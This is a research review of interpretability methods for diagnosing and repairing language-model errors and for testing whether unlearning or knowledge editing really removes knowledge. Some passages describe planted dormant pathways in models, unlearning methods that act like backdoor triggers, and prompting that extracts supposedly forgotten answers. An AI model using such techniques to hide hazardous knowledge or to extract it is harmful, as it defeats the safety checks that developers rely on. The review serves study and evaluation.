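An intervention can activate a dormant pathway by putting the model into a state that no ordinary input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) that three common methods, including DAS and SAE reconstruction, produce such states to some extent. They classify these states as harmless or pernicious.

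A departure is harmless for many purposes if it changes only things that don't affect later computation. When we patch h₃ alone in the three-neuron network, the state becomes (1, 0, 3). No input produces this state, because h₁ and h₃ are normally equal, but the mismatch in h₁ doesn't affect the output. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives (2, 1, 1). Here h₂ supplies 2 of the output's 3, although it supplies nothing in ordinary runs, so this departure is pernicious for anyone who claims to have found the normal route.

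A pernicious departure doesn't require a trained direction. Grant and colleagues built a small network with three units, which puts an input in class A if the sum of their outputs is positive. Ordinary class-A inputs activate the first or second unit but never the third. Class-B inputs, which come in two kinds, activate none. They then took the difference between the two classes' average states and added it to class-B states as a steering vector, which made the network put both kinds in class A. For one kind, the vector activated the first unit, as some real class-A inputs do. For the other, it activated only the third. Steering thus worked through a normal route for one kind and a dormant pathway for the other, and the network's classifications didn't reveal the difference.

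Using a dormant pathway can also cause new errors. In an extended version of the network, a signal from the context can push an input into a third class, C. Signals between 0.75 and 1 are too weak to do this alone, but they push the input into C when the patch has activated the dormant unit. A repair can therefore pass every test in one context and fail in another.

Grant and colleagues tried to keep interventions closer to the model's natural states by penalising departures from them during training. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced the departures without making the interventions less accurate. They stress that this lowers the risk of activating dormant pathways but doesn't remove it. They have no general rule for separating harmless departures from harmful ones, because the distinction depends on the claim being made.

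### Can dormant pathways be detected?

In ordinary models, nobody knows which successful interventions worked through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt but could activate when an intervention pushed the model into an unusual state. The researchers could then switch the pathways off to see which interventions depended on them.

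Liu and Chen tested whether a patched state's distance from the nearest natural state can identify successes that came by the wrong route. On a task about "he" and "she", distance scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on the scale used in AxBench's detection test, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Interventions that used a planted pathway were, if anything, closer to natural states than the others.

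Their own test looks at what happens later in the model. For each later MLP neuron, they record the range of values it takes in ordinary runs that end in the same answer. They repeat the intervention while keeping every neuron within its range, and compute

(margin without limits − margin with limits) / typical natural margin,

where the margin is the logit gap in favour of the model's answer. A high value means that the answer depended on neurons behaving abnormally. The test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their ranges. Liu and Chen treat these scores as an upper limit, because the test blocks exactly what such pathways do. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal, the scores in the three larger models fell to between 0.39 and 0.70. A more elaborate version did better in some models but was still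 unreliable.

Training made the problem worse. When Liu and Chen ran DAS on models with the more visible kinds of planted pathway, between 81% and 100% of its successes on the "he" and "she" task relied mainly on those pathways. They had not directed DAS to the pathways, but using them was an easy way to lower its loss.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, by contrast, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal ranges. But in Qwen2.5-7B, when the researchers barred DAS from the directions that normally carry the information, about 30% of its successes on subject–verb agreement showed signs of a wrong route.

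The low figures for GPT-2 and Pythia are compatible with the thousands of locations where Tanyel and Ayvaz found effects that the whole state didn't produce. Those effects run mostly through changes in attention, which need not push any MLP neuron outside its normal range, so Liu and Chen's test can miss them. A low score on that test is therefore weak evidence that an intervention used the normal route.

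### Tracing the route of a repair

Before they intervene, researchers can begin to check whether a repair uses the model's own computation by recording the activity of the part they plan to change, both when the model is right and when it is wrong. If the activity looks the same in both cases, as it did for neuron N, the repair can't be restoring activity that was missing when the model was wrong.

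The next step is to use a replacement value that occurs naturally in the model. Lamsiyah and colleagues list such values among the controls for edits to SAE features, and note that an edit can leave the model in an unnatural state even if it avoids reconstruction error. If an optimised vector corrects the answer but the complete state from a correct run doesn't, the vector is probably using another route. The layer-10 attention repair of the decimal error passes this check because it copied real states, but the combination of those states with the rest of the chat run may never occur naturally.

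Researchers can then trace where the information comes from and where it goes. Makelov and colleagues did this for the residual-stream direction in GPT-2 and found that the heads thought to compute the position of the repeated name write along it. They also calculated which direction would most shift the attention of the heads that copy the other name. Its cosine similarity with the trained direction was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The trained direction therefore lies between parts that produce the information and parts that use it. This is much stronger evidence of a normal route than the 140.7% effect, which the training objective may have inflated. Makelov and colleagues recommend looking for directions in the residual stream because, at the last token, everything that earlier layers contribute has to pass through it and so cannot bypass the patch.

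A more direct test is to apply the repair but block its proposed route by holding the components on that route at their values from the failing run, as in the experiment suggested for the two repairs of the decimal error. Researchers can also do the reverse, letting those components respond while holding the other later components at their values from the failing run. If the answer is correct only when the components on the route can respond, and they stay within their usual ranges, the repair probably acts through them.

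Self-repair complicates this test because a backup can take over when the named route is blocked. A repair may therefore survive blocking even if the model normally uses that route. To check for this, researchers can block the same route in runs that the model gets right without any repair and see whether the same backup becomes active.

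## Does the explanation account for the model's errors?

A repair targets an error, but researchers usually build circuits from tasks the model does well and score them on how much of that performance they preserve. Such a circuit may accurately describe how the model reaches right answers but leave out whatever causes its errors. The sentence about Mary and John is a good test case because few language-model behaviours have been studied as much.

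### How GPT-2 Small finds the right name

In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", Mary is the indirect object, the person who receives something, and John is the subject. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, proposed that GPT-2 Small identifies the names in the sentence, discards any that appears twice and outputs the one that remains. Their circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Three groups of heads do the main work:

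- Duplicate token heads act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and record its position.
- S-inhibition heads (S for subject) act at the end of the sentence. They read this record and steer later heads away from "John".
- Name mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

Four other groups give further help with detecting repetition, lower the scores of names, or act as backups.

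To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over sentences with three different names. These averages contain no information about which name is repeated. In the full model, the logit for the right name was on average 3.56 higher than for the wrong one, and the circuit kept 87% of this gap.

We can learn little about errors from the average, because GPT-2 Small prefers the right name in 99.3% of these sentences. A circuit that always chose the right name would agree with the model 99.3% of the time without reproducing any of its errors.

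Wang and colleagues used their circuit to predict one kind of error. If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. To test this, they added a middle sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", that repeated the right name as well. The model rated the wrong name as more likely in 23.4% of these passages, compared with 0.4% when the middle sentence repeated the wrong name instead. This is good evidence that the model relies on repetition, though they accept that someone could have found such examples without the circuit.

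However, the circuit performs better on these passages than the model does. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) found that when "Mary" appeared three times, the model's average logit gap fell from 3.48 to 1.23, while the circuit's stayed at about 3.1. The circuit includes paths to the duplicate token heads from the second "John" but not from the repeated "Mary", so those heads never receive the information that misleads the model. Restoring the missing paths added 20 connections to the original 110 and lowered the circuit's gap to 0.97, much closer to the model's 1.23.

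### Scoring right and wrong answers separately

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, checked whether circuits reproduce the errors that models make on ordinary prompts. They split agreement into two scores:

correct agreement = P(circuit and model choose the same answer | model is right)

error agreement = P(circuit and model choose the same answer | model is wrong).

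A circuit matches an error only if it gives the same wrong answer. GPT-2 Small made 884 errors on 100,000 sentences like the one about Mary and John. The researchers scored each circuit on all 884 errors and on 10,000 of the sentences the model got right.

They compared the published circuit with circuits from three automated methods. ACDC tests connections one by one and removes those that hardly affect the output. EAP-IG uses gradients to estimate how much each connection matters, and Edge Pruning trains a switch for each connection. All three are designed to match the model's next-token probabilities, whether or not its answer is correct. The table gives the results under mean ablation, which the original test of the published circuit also used.

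| Circuit | Size | Average logit gap kept | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 26 heads | 96% | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 117% | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 99% | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 256–268 connections | 149% | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The third column measures the gap relative to an empty circuit, and a value above 100% means the circuit prefers the right name more strongly than the model does. Tossing a coin would reproduce half of the model's errors, but these circuits reproduce fewer than half. They usually choose the right name where the model chooses the wrong one, so unreliability on difficult sentences doesn't fully explain the mismatch.

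How much better a circuit reproduces a model's correct answers than its errors depends on the ablation and the task. When Zhang and colleagues ablated with states from individual three-name sentences instead of averages, the published circuit reproduced 40.6% of the model's errors, but its agreement with the correct answers fell to 91.2%. They also tested a small model on completing the documentation of Python functions, which it gets wrong about 35% of the time. An EAP-IG circuit for that task matched 69.4% of the errors and 65.6% of the correct answers.

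The rarity of errors only partly explains why circuits match them less often than right answers. One circuit was built from science questions, 38% of which Gemma-2 2B got wrong. With 1% of the model's connections, that circuit matched 80.3% of the model's right answers but only 54.4% of its wrong ones. For GPT-2 Small, giving errors half of the total weight in the ACDC search raised the circuit's agreement with the model's errors from 9.3% to 37.0%, but lowered its agreement with right answers from 98.7% to 91.0%. In 100,000 sentences, the reweighted circuit would match about 245 more errors and about 7,600 fewer right answers.

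Models also tend to prefer their wrong answers by small margins, so a small disturbance can change the answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared errors with right answers that the model had preferred by a similar margin. The published circuit still reproduced 94.9% of these right answers and only 14.8% of the errors, so small margins explain little of its failure. They matter much more for Llama-3.1-8B on a set of difficult science questions. A circuit with 2% of the connections reproduced 80.0% of right answers before the margins were matched and 46.7% afterward, compared with 54.9% of errors.

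### Restoring what the circuit left out

Zhang and colleagues then searched for the missing parts of the published circuit. They considered 3,574 possible additions, each a single head at one position in the sentence. They wanted a small set that would raise error agreement while lowering correct agreement by less than half a percentage point. The search selected 63 additions, which they tested on 26,000 other sentences, including 225 that the model got wrong.

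| Circuit | Error agreement | Correct agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 14.2% | 99.34% |
| Published, with a constant bias towards the repeated name | 20.4% | 98.93% |
| Published, with comparable random additions | 17.3–41.3% (median 29.3%) | not reported |
| Published, with the 63 selected additions | 75.1% | 98.93% |

The bias control rules out that the larger circuit is simply more likely to choose the repeated name. The random additions typically doubled error agreement, which suggests that part of the improvement comes from size. But even the best random set produced much less agreement than the selected one.

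With only 225 errors, the true error agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 69% to 81%. The loss in correct agreement is less certain. In the larger test it was 0.41 points, but right answers are so common that this means 106 lost matches, against 137 gained on errors. In a separate sample of 5,200 sentences, the loss was 0.85 points, which would mean about 220 lost matches in the larger test.

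The additions also outnumber the 26 parts of the circuit they extend, even though they serve mainly to explain fewer than 1% of sentences. The combined circuit is still small, at about 2.5% of the heads and positions considered, but explaining the errors takes more than a minor correction to the published account.

### Why the model answered "Courtney"

One of the errors is "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to". The right answer is "Sara", but GPT-2 Small prefers "Courtney". The published circuit chooses "Sara", and the extended circuit reproduces the error. Zhang and colleagues traced it through three steps:

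1. Some of the added heads carry information about the object, "bone".
2. This information changes how the S-inhibition heads read the repeated name.
3. The changed signal makes the name movers attend more to "Courtney" and copy it.

They tested this account on all 137 errors that the additions had recovered. When they put the changed S-inhibition signal into the published circuit, the circuit produced the wrong name in 120 cases. The heads that normally produce the right name can therefore produce the error when their inputs change.

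Next, they replaced the information that the added heads took from the object with what those heads would have taken from "snack". The rest of the sentence and the attention to the object stayed the same. This restored the right name in 107 cases. When they repeated the swap but held the S-inhibition outputs at their earlier values, 68 of the 107 corrections disappeared.

Inserting the proposed cause produces the error, changing it removes the error, and blocking the proposed route undoes most of the correction. These results support the diagnosis much better than a successful correction alone would. The account is incomplete, because 39 corrections remained after the blocking and Zhang and colleagues don't know which property of the object matters. They also found a second influence, from five first-layer heads that change how later heads retrieve the correct name. Restoring that change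 alone reproduced 35 of the 137 errors.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, also found that the object matters. They gave GPT-2 Small 300 similar sentences and counted any next word other than the right name as an error, a stricter definition than Zhang and colleagues'. The model failed on 42 of the 45 sentences in which someone gave "the keys", compared with 19 of the other 255. The SAE feature most strongly associated with failure was labelled "cryptographic keys", which suggests that the model was confusing two kinds of key. But switching this feature off did not prevent the errors, and the number of right answers to the 45 sentences fell from three to two.

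### Correcting an error without removing its cause

If a circuit gives the right answer where the model gives a wrong one, the circuit leaves out something that contributes to the error. A repair designed from that circuit may still correct the error by outweighing its cause. In an invented example, the published circuit favours "Sara" by 2 and the influence of the object, "bone", subtracts 2.5. The total is −0.5, so the model answers "Courtney". Researchers who know only the circuit add a constant 1 in favour of the name that isn't repeated. The total becomes +0.5 and the answer is right, but "bone" still subtracts 2.5. In a sentence where the object subtracts 3.5, the same repair leaves a total of −0.5 and the error remains. Removing the object's influence would correct the answers to both sentences.

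Other repairs suggested by the circuit, such as strengthening the name movers, could make the wrong answer more likely. These heads normally copy the right name, but in the traced error they copy "Courtney".

Defenders of the published circuit can fairly reply that Wang and colleagues set out to explain how GPT-2 Small does the task, not why it sometimes fails. But if the circuit explains only the model's successes, a repair built on it can't count as a diagnosis of the model's errors. Matching an error doesn't prove a diagnosis either. With only two names to choose from, a circuit can easily make the same mistake as the model for a different reason, and Zhang and colleagues call error agreement necessary but not sufficient.

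### Starting from the errors

Researchers can instead begin with a model's errors and look for the parts that produce them, but these parts may also be needed for right answers. Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, searched Llama-3.1-8B for attention heads that help reproduce its confident wrong answers to four-option questions. Switching off all these heads cut accuracy to 20%, which is worse than guessing and about the same as switching off random heads.

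Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, therefore search for parts that they can switch off without losing right answers. They work with rows of the MLP weight matrices, each of which computes one number. Their method has five steps:

1. Collect questions that the model gets wrong, and have another AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, correct each answer with as few changes as possible. Also collect questions that the model gets right.
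2. Give every row an on–off switch. Train the switches so that the model becomes more likely to write the corrected answers and stays likely to write its own right ones.
3. Let the model answer each failed question four times with the chosen rows off. Use reinforcement learning to adjust the switches in favour of the better answers.
4. Turn rows back on if the correction works without switching them off.
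5. Fine-tune only the rows that remain off, starting from their original weights, and leave the rest of the model unchanged.

The reinforcement learning scores each answer by its final result and its reasoning, giving a reward r. It then compares the four answers to the same question through

A = (r − average r) / standard deviation of r,

and adjusts the switches to make answers with a positive A more likely.

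Liu and colleagues applied this to Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each model they built five sets of 100 maths problems around recurring errors, such as mistakes in calculating an average after dropping the lowest score. Switching off 0.26–0.44% of the rows raised Qwen's accuracy on its sets from 0–4% to 76–94%. For Llama, switching off 0.60–0.74% raised accuracy from 1–36% to 92–95%.

They also repaired a mixture of errors from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and tested the fine-tuned models on separate questions. The "first search only" comparison leaves out steps 3 and 4.

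| Method | GSM8K, Qwen | GSM8K, Llama | Eight other benchmarks, Qwen | Eight other benchmarks, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 80% | 73% | 66.6% | 62.4% |
| RESCUE | 91% | 77% | 66.6% | 61.3% |
| First search only | 87% | 73% | 65.0% | 60.0% |
| LoRA | 88% | 50% | 66.8% | 56.6% |

Each result comes from one random seed, so the three- or four-point differences between methods may not be reliable. The advantage over LoRA on Llama is much larger, although it partly reflects how badly LoRA damaged that model.

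### A cause or a useful place to edit?

Liu and colleagues define an error circuit as a small set of units whose suppression corrects failures while preserving right answers. Because the search selects units for this effect, finding such a set is weak evidence that its units caused the failures.

A search over so many switches also has many ways to fit the problems it is given. Llama-3.1-8B has about 1.05 million of these rows, so even 0.6% of them is more than 6,000. Each search used 80 of the 100 problems in a set, and the reported accuracy covers all 100. Memorising those 80 can't explain all of the improvement, because Qwen originally solved at most four problems per set and reached 91–94% on four of its sets. That requires at least 11 correct answers among the 20 problems left out of the search.

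As a control, Liu and colleagues also ran the same training starting from ten random sets of rows of the same size. On two kinds of error per model, these sets averaged between 0% and 13.5%, compared with 90–95% for the selected rows. The selected rows are therefore much better places to intervene than random ones, even when the random ones are given some optimisation. But the control covers only switching rows off, not the fine-tuning that follows. Trained edits to random attention heads sometimes made Alpaca as truthful as the benchmark did, so fine-tuning random rows might work too.

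Rewording the problems is a better test of whether the rows cause a particular reasoning error. Liu and colleagues did this while keeping the names, numbers and answers the same, then switched off the rows they had already found. Accuracy rose by an average of 46 percentage points for Llama but only 15 for Qwen. On problems about dropping the lowest score, Qwen's accuracy had risen from 4% to 94% with the original wording, but rose only from 3% to 16% with the new wording. If the selected rows were the main cause of the reasoning error, the correction should have worked better on the reworded problems.

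When they repeated the whole search on reworded versions of two other Qwen sets, accuracy reached 95% on both, compared with 42% and 25% for the original rows. The method can evidently find an effective set of rows for each wording. If the new rows overlap little with the old ones, that would suggest either that the wording changes the cause of the error or that many different sets of rows can correct the same error.

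Some of RESCUE's gain in maths may come from a general change, such as a better way of setting out answers, rather than from removing a fault in mathematical reasoning. Using RESCUE to repair Qwen's errors on medical questions raised its GSM8K score from 80% to 86%, more than half the gain from repairing maths errors directly. LoRA training on the medical questions raised it to 85%. The medical repair also increased Qwen's accuracy on the failed medical questions from 3% to 78.5%, but raised its score on the wider medical benchmark, MedMCQA, only from 59% to 60%.

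The results for Llama on reworded problems are the best evidence that RESCUE sometimes finds rows that contribute to a recurring error. To test whether these rows cause the error, researchers could record their outputs while the model makes it and insert those outputs into runs on similar problems that the model solves. If this produces the same mistake, and inserting the outputs of equally active rows from elsewhere in the model doesn't, the selected rows are probably part of the cause. If the model still answers correctly, switching off the selected rows may be a useful repair for an error that arises elsewhere in the model.

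## Does a removed capability stay removed?

Researchers can test an explanation of where a model stores some knowledge by deleting the knowledge there. If the explanation is right and the model keeps no copy elsewhere, the model should fail every question that depends on that knowledge, including questions nobody thought of when designing the deletion.

Unlearning means training or editing a model so that it no longer shows some knowledge or capability. Developers want it for private data that got into the training text and for dangerous knowledge, such as how to attack computer systems. Most unlearning methods train the model to do badly on one set of texts and well on everything else, without using a mechanistic explanation to choose which weights to change. They are a useful comparison for targeted repair because they show what happens to knowledge when nobody targets its source.

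### Removal and suppression

A repair can remove information from the weights or only suppress it, which leaves the information there but stops the model from expressing it under some conditions. The two look the same on the original test question, so researchers need other tests to distinguish them.

| Test | After removal | After suppression |
|---|---|---|
| The same question in other words | The model still fails | The model may answer correctly |
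| The same fact in another answer format | No better than guessing | May be better than guessing |
| Further training on half of the deleted facts, then questions about the other half | No better than guessing | The other half may come back |

The test in the last row works only if the facts are independent, so that knowing half of them doesn't help anyone work out the other half. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, a 2024 post, explains that the extra training makes the model try to answer, so if it still fails on the other half, the information is probably gone. The post also describes removal as a stronger goal than resistance to jailbreaks, because a model that withstands every known jailbreak may still fail against a new one.

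Guessing can be quite successful, though. In *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (Xinzhiyuan) describes how Shone and Dunlap disrupted the neurons a model used to recall that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*. The model then named Jorge Luis Borges, another Latin American writer. If the question had offered four authors and only García Márquez was Latin American, the model would probably have chosen him. Tests of removal should therefore use a model that never learned the fact as the baseline, and its score may be well above zero.

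### Cybersecurity knowledge in public models

In a second study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap examined publicly available models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. They concluded that most of the training methods "appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it".

The usual test is WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions that the model answers with a letter from A to D. After unlearning, some of the models scored close to 25%, the level expected from guessing. But a model that answers "A" every time also scores about 25%, even if unlearning removed none of its knowledge. Shone and Dunlap therefore removed the letters and compared the probabilities the model gave to the full text of each answer. According to 新智元, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first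 on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

The conclusion in Shone and Dunlap's own summary fits that count, but it is about methods rather than models, and one method can produce several models. The count is also crude, since "most" could mean anything from 51% to 99% of the questions. Even a model with no knowledge of cybersecurity would rank the right answer first on a quarter of the questions by luck, and perhaps on more if the right answers read better than the wrong ones.

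The methods lowered scores in two main ways. One group made cybersecurity text act as a trigger that disrupts the model's internal computation, while other text leaves it working normally. Shone and Dunlap compare this to a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes a model's behaviour when a certain input appears. According to 新智元, the methods that looked most successful on the standard test belong to this group.

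The other group of methods blocked the answer near the output. It includes gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the unwanted text less likely, as well as NPO, SimNPO and TAR. In these models, the right answer seems to form partway through the layers, and later layers then suppress it. Training produced this suppression largely by increasing the activity of neurons that respond to all kinds of text, by 3 to 50 times in most cases and by hundreds of times in TAR. An explanation of where the model stores facts about cybersecurity would not identify these neurons.

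The count of 14 may understate how much the models retain. In models unlearned with two other methods, K-FADE and CUT, the right answer came first only 32–47% of the time. An intervention that taught the models no cybersecurity raised this to 72–84%. If those percentages refer to questions the models had known, these models are not among the 14 but still had most of their knowledge.

Suppression and removal can also occur together. RMU is an unlearning method that redirects a model's internal states on hazardous text. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a 2024 post, found that RMU mostly floods the residual stream with "junk" when the model processes such text, which makes the model incoherent. A significant part of the hazardous knowledge remained in the model, but some was removed.

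Suppression may be enough for a company that controls all access to its model. It gives less protection when the weights are public, because anyone can change them. Complete removal has a drawback too, since cybersecurity knowledge also helps people fix vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* therefore aims to restrict such knowledge as narrowly as possible while trusted users keep access to it.

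### Two authors who never existed

With real knowledge, it is hard to say what a model would know if it had never read the deleted texts. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, avoided this problem by using TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Microsoft Research presented their study in November 2026 under the title *Forgotten, or just hidden?*

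They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small Meta model, on all 200 authors and then used several methods to make it forget two of them, who account for 40 questions. The standard measure, Forget Quality, compares the result with a model never trained on those two authors. It is the p-value of a statistical test, so a score near 1 means the test found no difference. With only 40 questions, the test could miss a fairly large difference.

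Next, another language model wrote and refined prompts in eight styles for each question, meant to draw out the forgotten answers. A third model scored each response from 0 to 1 for how much of the right answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a leak.

| Unlearning method | Forget Quality | Leaks, all eight styles | Leaks, direct questions | Leaks, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
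| None | not reported | 87.5% | not reported | not reported |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% | 77.5% | 47.5% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% | 80.0% | 45.0% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% | 82.5% | 70.0% |

The direct questions are barely disguised, yet they produced leaks about as often as the average style did, so clever prompting doesn't seem to be the main reason for the high leak rates. Much of the contrast with Forget Quality may arise because Forget Quality depends on the probabilities a model gives to prepared right and wrong answers, while the leak rate depends on what the model writes.

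Gupta and colleagues compare the leak rates with those of the original model, but not with those of a model that was never trained on the two authors, which would probably produce some "leaks" too. In the study's main example, the SimNPO model correctly gives Kuwait City as the birthplace of an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, which many people could guess from the name. The judge also makes mistakes. When the same model said the author's parents were an architect and a journalist, instead of a florist and a game developer, the judge scored the answer 0.739. One of the researchers checked ten responses and agreed with the judge on seven. The judge counted seven leaks and the researcher six, so the judge's mistakes partly cancelled out, but ten hand-picked responses are too few to estimate an error rate.

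In one response, the AltPO model correctly stated that Al-Kuwaiti had won the Prix Goncourt, a French literary prize. The NPO model repeated, word for word, a sentence about how the other author's parents had influenced his writing. Models without this information could hardly have given these responses, so at least part of what these methods had supposedly deleted was still in the weights.

When the researchers asked the same questions in seven other languages, only 33 of 1,116 responses (2.95%) counted as leaks. That is closer to what removal would produce, but a leak here meant enough overlap in wording with the reference answer, a different measure from the judge's. There were no leaks in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese. If the researchers compared answers in those scripts with English references, they would have found little overlap whatever the model knew. They also give no figure for translated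 questions before unlearning, so the model may never have been able to answer them.

### Edited facts that revert

Replacing a fact raises the same question as deleting one, since the old fact may survive alongside the new one. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to ordinary questions but gives the old one when certain text comes before the question. In their example, an edit changes the US president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump. The edited model completes "The President of the United States is" with "Donald Trump", but answers "Joe Biden" if the prompt first asks whether Joe Biden is the president.

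One study tested seven editing methods, including ROME, on three models. On standard tests in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the edits succeeded in at least 94.9% of cases. When an encyclopedia summary of the old answer came before the prompt, the model reverted to that answer in 70% of cases with PMET and 73% with AlphaEdit, both recent methods, and in 55% with ROME. When a question containing the old answer came first, the model reverted in 29–40% of cases across all seven methods.

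These rates don't apply to edited facts in general, because Xie and colleagues built their test set from cases that already met their definition of a superficial edit. The introductory text also names the old answer, and language models often copy names from their prompts, so a model that had completely lost the old fact might still say "Joe Biden" after reading about him. A control could name someone who was never president, such as Angela Merkel. If the model then answered "Angela Merkel" about as often as it had answered "Joe Biden", the reversions would be weak evidence about what its weights still contain.

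In the study's internal measurements, the new answer ranked above the old one throughout the earlier layers at the last word of the subject, where ROME writes the new fact. This was true even in runs where the model reverted to the old answer. The introductory text weakened the new answer at that position but hardly strengthened the old one. Attention heads in later layers then brought the old answer to the end of the prompt. So the edit did change what the model looks up about the subject, but the old answer arrived by another route.

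Xie and colleagues conclude that some of these later heads, and particular directions in their output weights, contain the original knowledge. They found a similar pattern in models that had supposedly unlearned information. But heads that copy a name from the prompt would also bring it to the end, and their output weights would need to represent it. The Merkel control would also show whether the same heads carry any name in the prompt or only the one that used to be right.

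### Edits aimed at fact lookup

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that a mechanistic explanation can make an edit last. It starts from a two-stage account of factual recall, much like the one behind ROME, in which MLPs look up facts about a subject, such as an athlete's sport, and later components extract the answer.

Methods such as causal tracing choose parts of the model by their effect on the output. Guo and colleagues expected these methods to select mainly extraction components, because many different facts pass through the same few of them. Editing those components might stop the model from using a fact to answer one kind of question but leave it available for others. Editing the lookup stage should keep the fact from entering the residual stream at all.

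They compared the two kinds of edit in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, using 1,567 athletes from three sports and CounterFact, a broader set of facts. To find the lookup stage for sports, they trained a probe at each layer to read the athlete's sport and chose the MLPs in the layers where probe accuracy rose fastest. CounterFact has too many possible answers for this kind of probing, so they identified the components that act directly on the answer's score, then looked for the MLPs that influence the score most through those components.

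Next, they fine-tuned only the chosen parts to minimise

L = λ₁L_injection + λ₂L_retain + λ₃L_SFT.

The first term trains the model to give a false answer, such as the wrong sport. The second preserves other facts, and the third preserves the model's ability to predict ordinary text. The lookup, tracing and random selections contained equal numbers of weights. In other comparisons, the researchers trained random MLPs, all the MLPs or the whole model.

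Guo and colleagues edited models to give 16 or 64 athletes a different sport. Only the lookup edits carried over well to multiple-choice questions, where models chose the new answer more than 40 percentage points more often than after the other edits. The researchers then retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. As much as 63% of the forgotten information came back after edits chosen by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after lookup edits. They followed the method of Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger, who had earlier recovered 88% of the accuracy models had before unlearning, according to 新智元.

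Training all the MLPs could have changed the lookup MLPs in the same way, since it included them, but its edits were less robust. It seems that unrestricted training tends to change something other than the source of the fact. An analysis of which weights mattered most supports this, because both the tracing-based edits and the unrestricted ones affected a larger share of the extraction stage than of the lookup stage. The same tendency could explain why so many unlearning methods end up hiding knowledge.

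If the 20% is the share of athletes the model got right, it is below the 33% expected from guessing among three sports. A model that had simply lost the information should do about as well as guessing. The lower score suggests that the model was still giving the false answers from its edit, so the test shows that the edit was hard to undo but doesn't quite show that the original answers were gone.

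The retraining test was also informative for only one of the tasks. In the task that changed every athlete in one sport to golf, retraining easily brought back the old answers after every kind of edit, because learning the true sport of half the athletes reveals the sport of the others. With CounterFact, retraining brought back almost none of the old answers after any edit. The lookup edits did better on multiple-choice questions with CounterFact, but they had only a slight advantage when a whole sport changed.

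Guo and colleagues also trained new probes on the edited models. Probes in early layers could still read the original sport almost perfectly after the tracing-based edits, but did much worse after the lookup edits. This result agrees with the account but is partly circular, because the layers to edit were chosen using probes. The multiple-choice and retraining results don't have this problem.

### Later evidence on where to edit

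Guo and colleagues agree with Hase and colleagues that causal tracing is a poor guide to editing. They found that edits based on such methods often did no better than changing the whole model. Their own result suggests that edits based on a better account of the mechanism can succeed where those based on tracing fail. Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025) offer similar evidence in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*. They edited features they had identified in the weights and report that this removed knowledge of concepts more precisely and reliably.

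In 2024 work discussed by Guo and colleagues, Hong and colleagues targeted the MLPs where traces of deleted knowledge remained. They found no method that removed those traces unless their exact location was specified in advance. Facts spread over many neurons are also hard to target, because an explanation that names a few layers can be right about the region but give little guidance on what to delete within it. Removing 15 of the 18 facts that Shone and Dunlap tested took changes to between 44 and 273 neurons per fact, according to 新智元.

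An edit can also last without removing the fact it targeted. If it stops the model from recognising an athlete's name, the model will fail every question about that athlete's sport, in every format, even if the edited weights never stored the sport. Asking about the athlete's nationality or team would reveal this. Guo and colleagues checked that the model kept its facts about other athletes, which rules out general damage but not a failure to recognise the athletes they targeted.

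If researchers choose where a model stores knowledge, they can test more directly whether knowing the location makes removal last longer. Selective gradient masking, a method from Anthropic's fellowship programme, controls which weights learn from hazardous text during training, so that developers can delete those weights afterwards. Like concept ablation fine-tuning, it intervenes before the model has settled on its own way of storing the knowledge. According to a summary of the research, restoring the deleted capability took seven times as much retraining as it did after traditional unlearning. Removal therefore does seem to last longer when the location is known.

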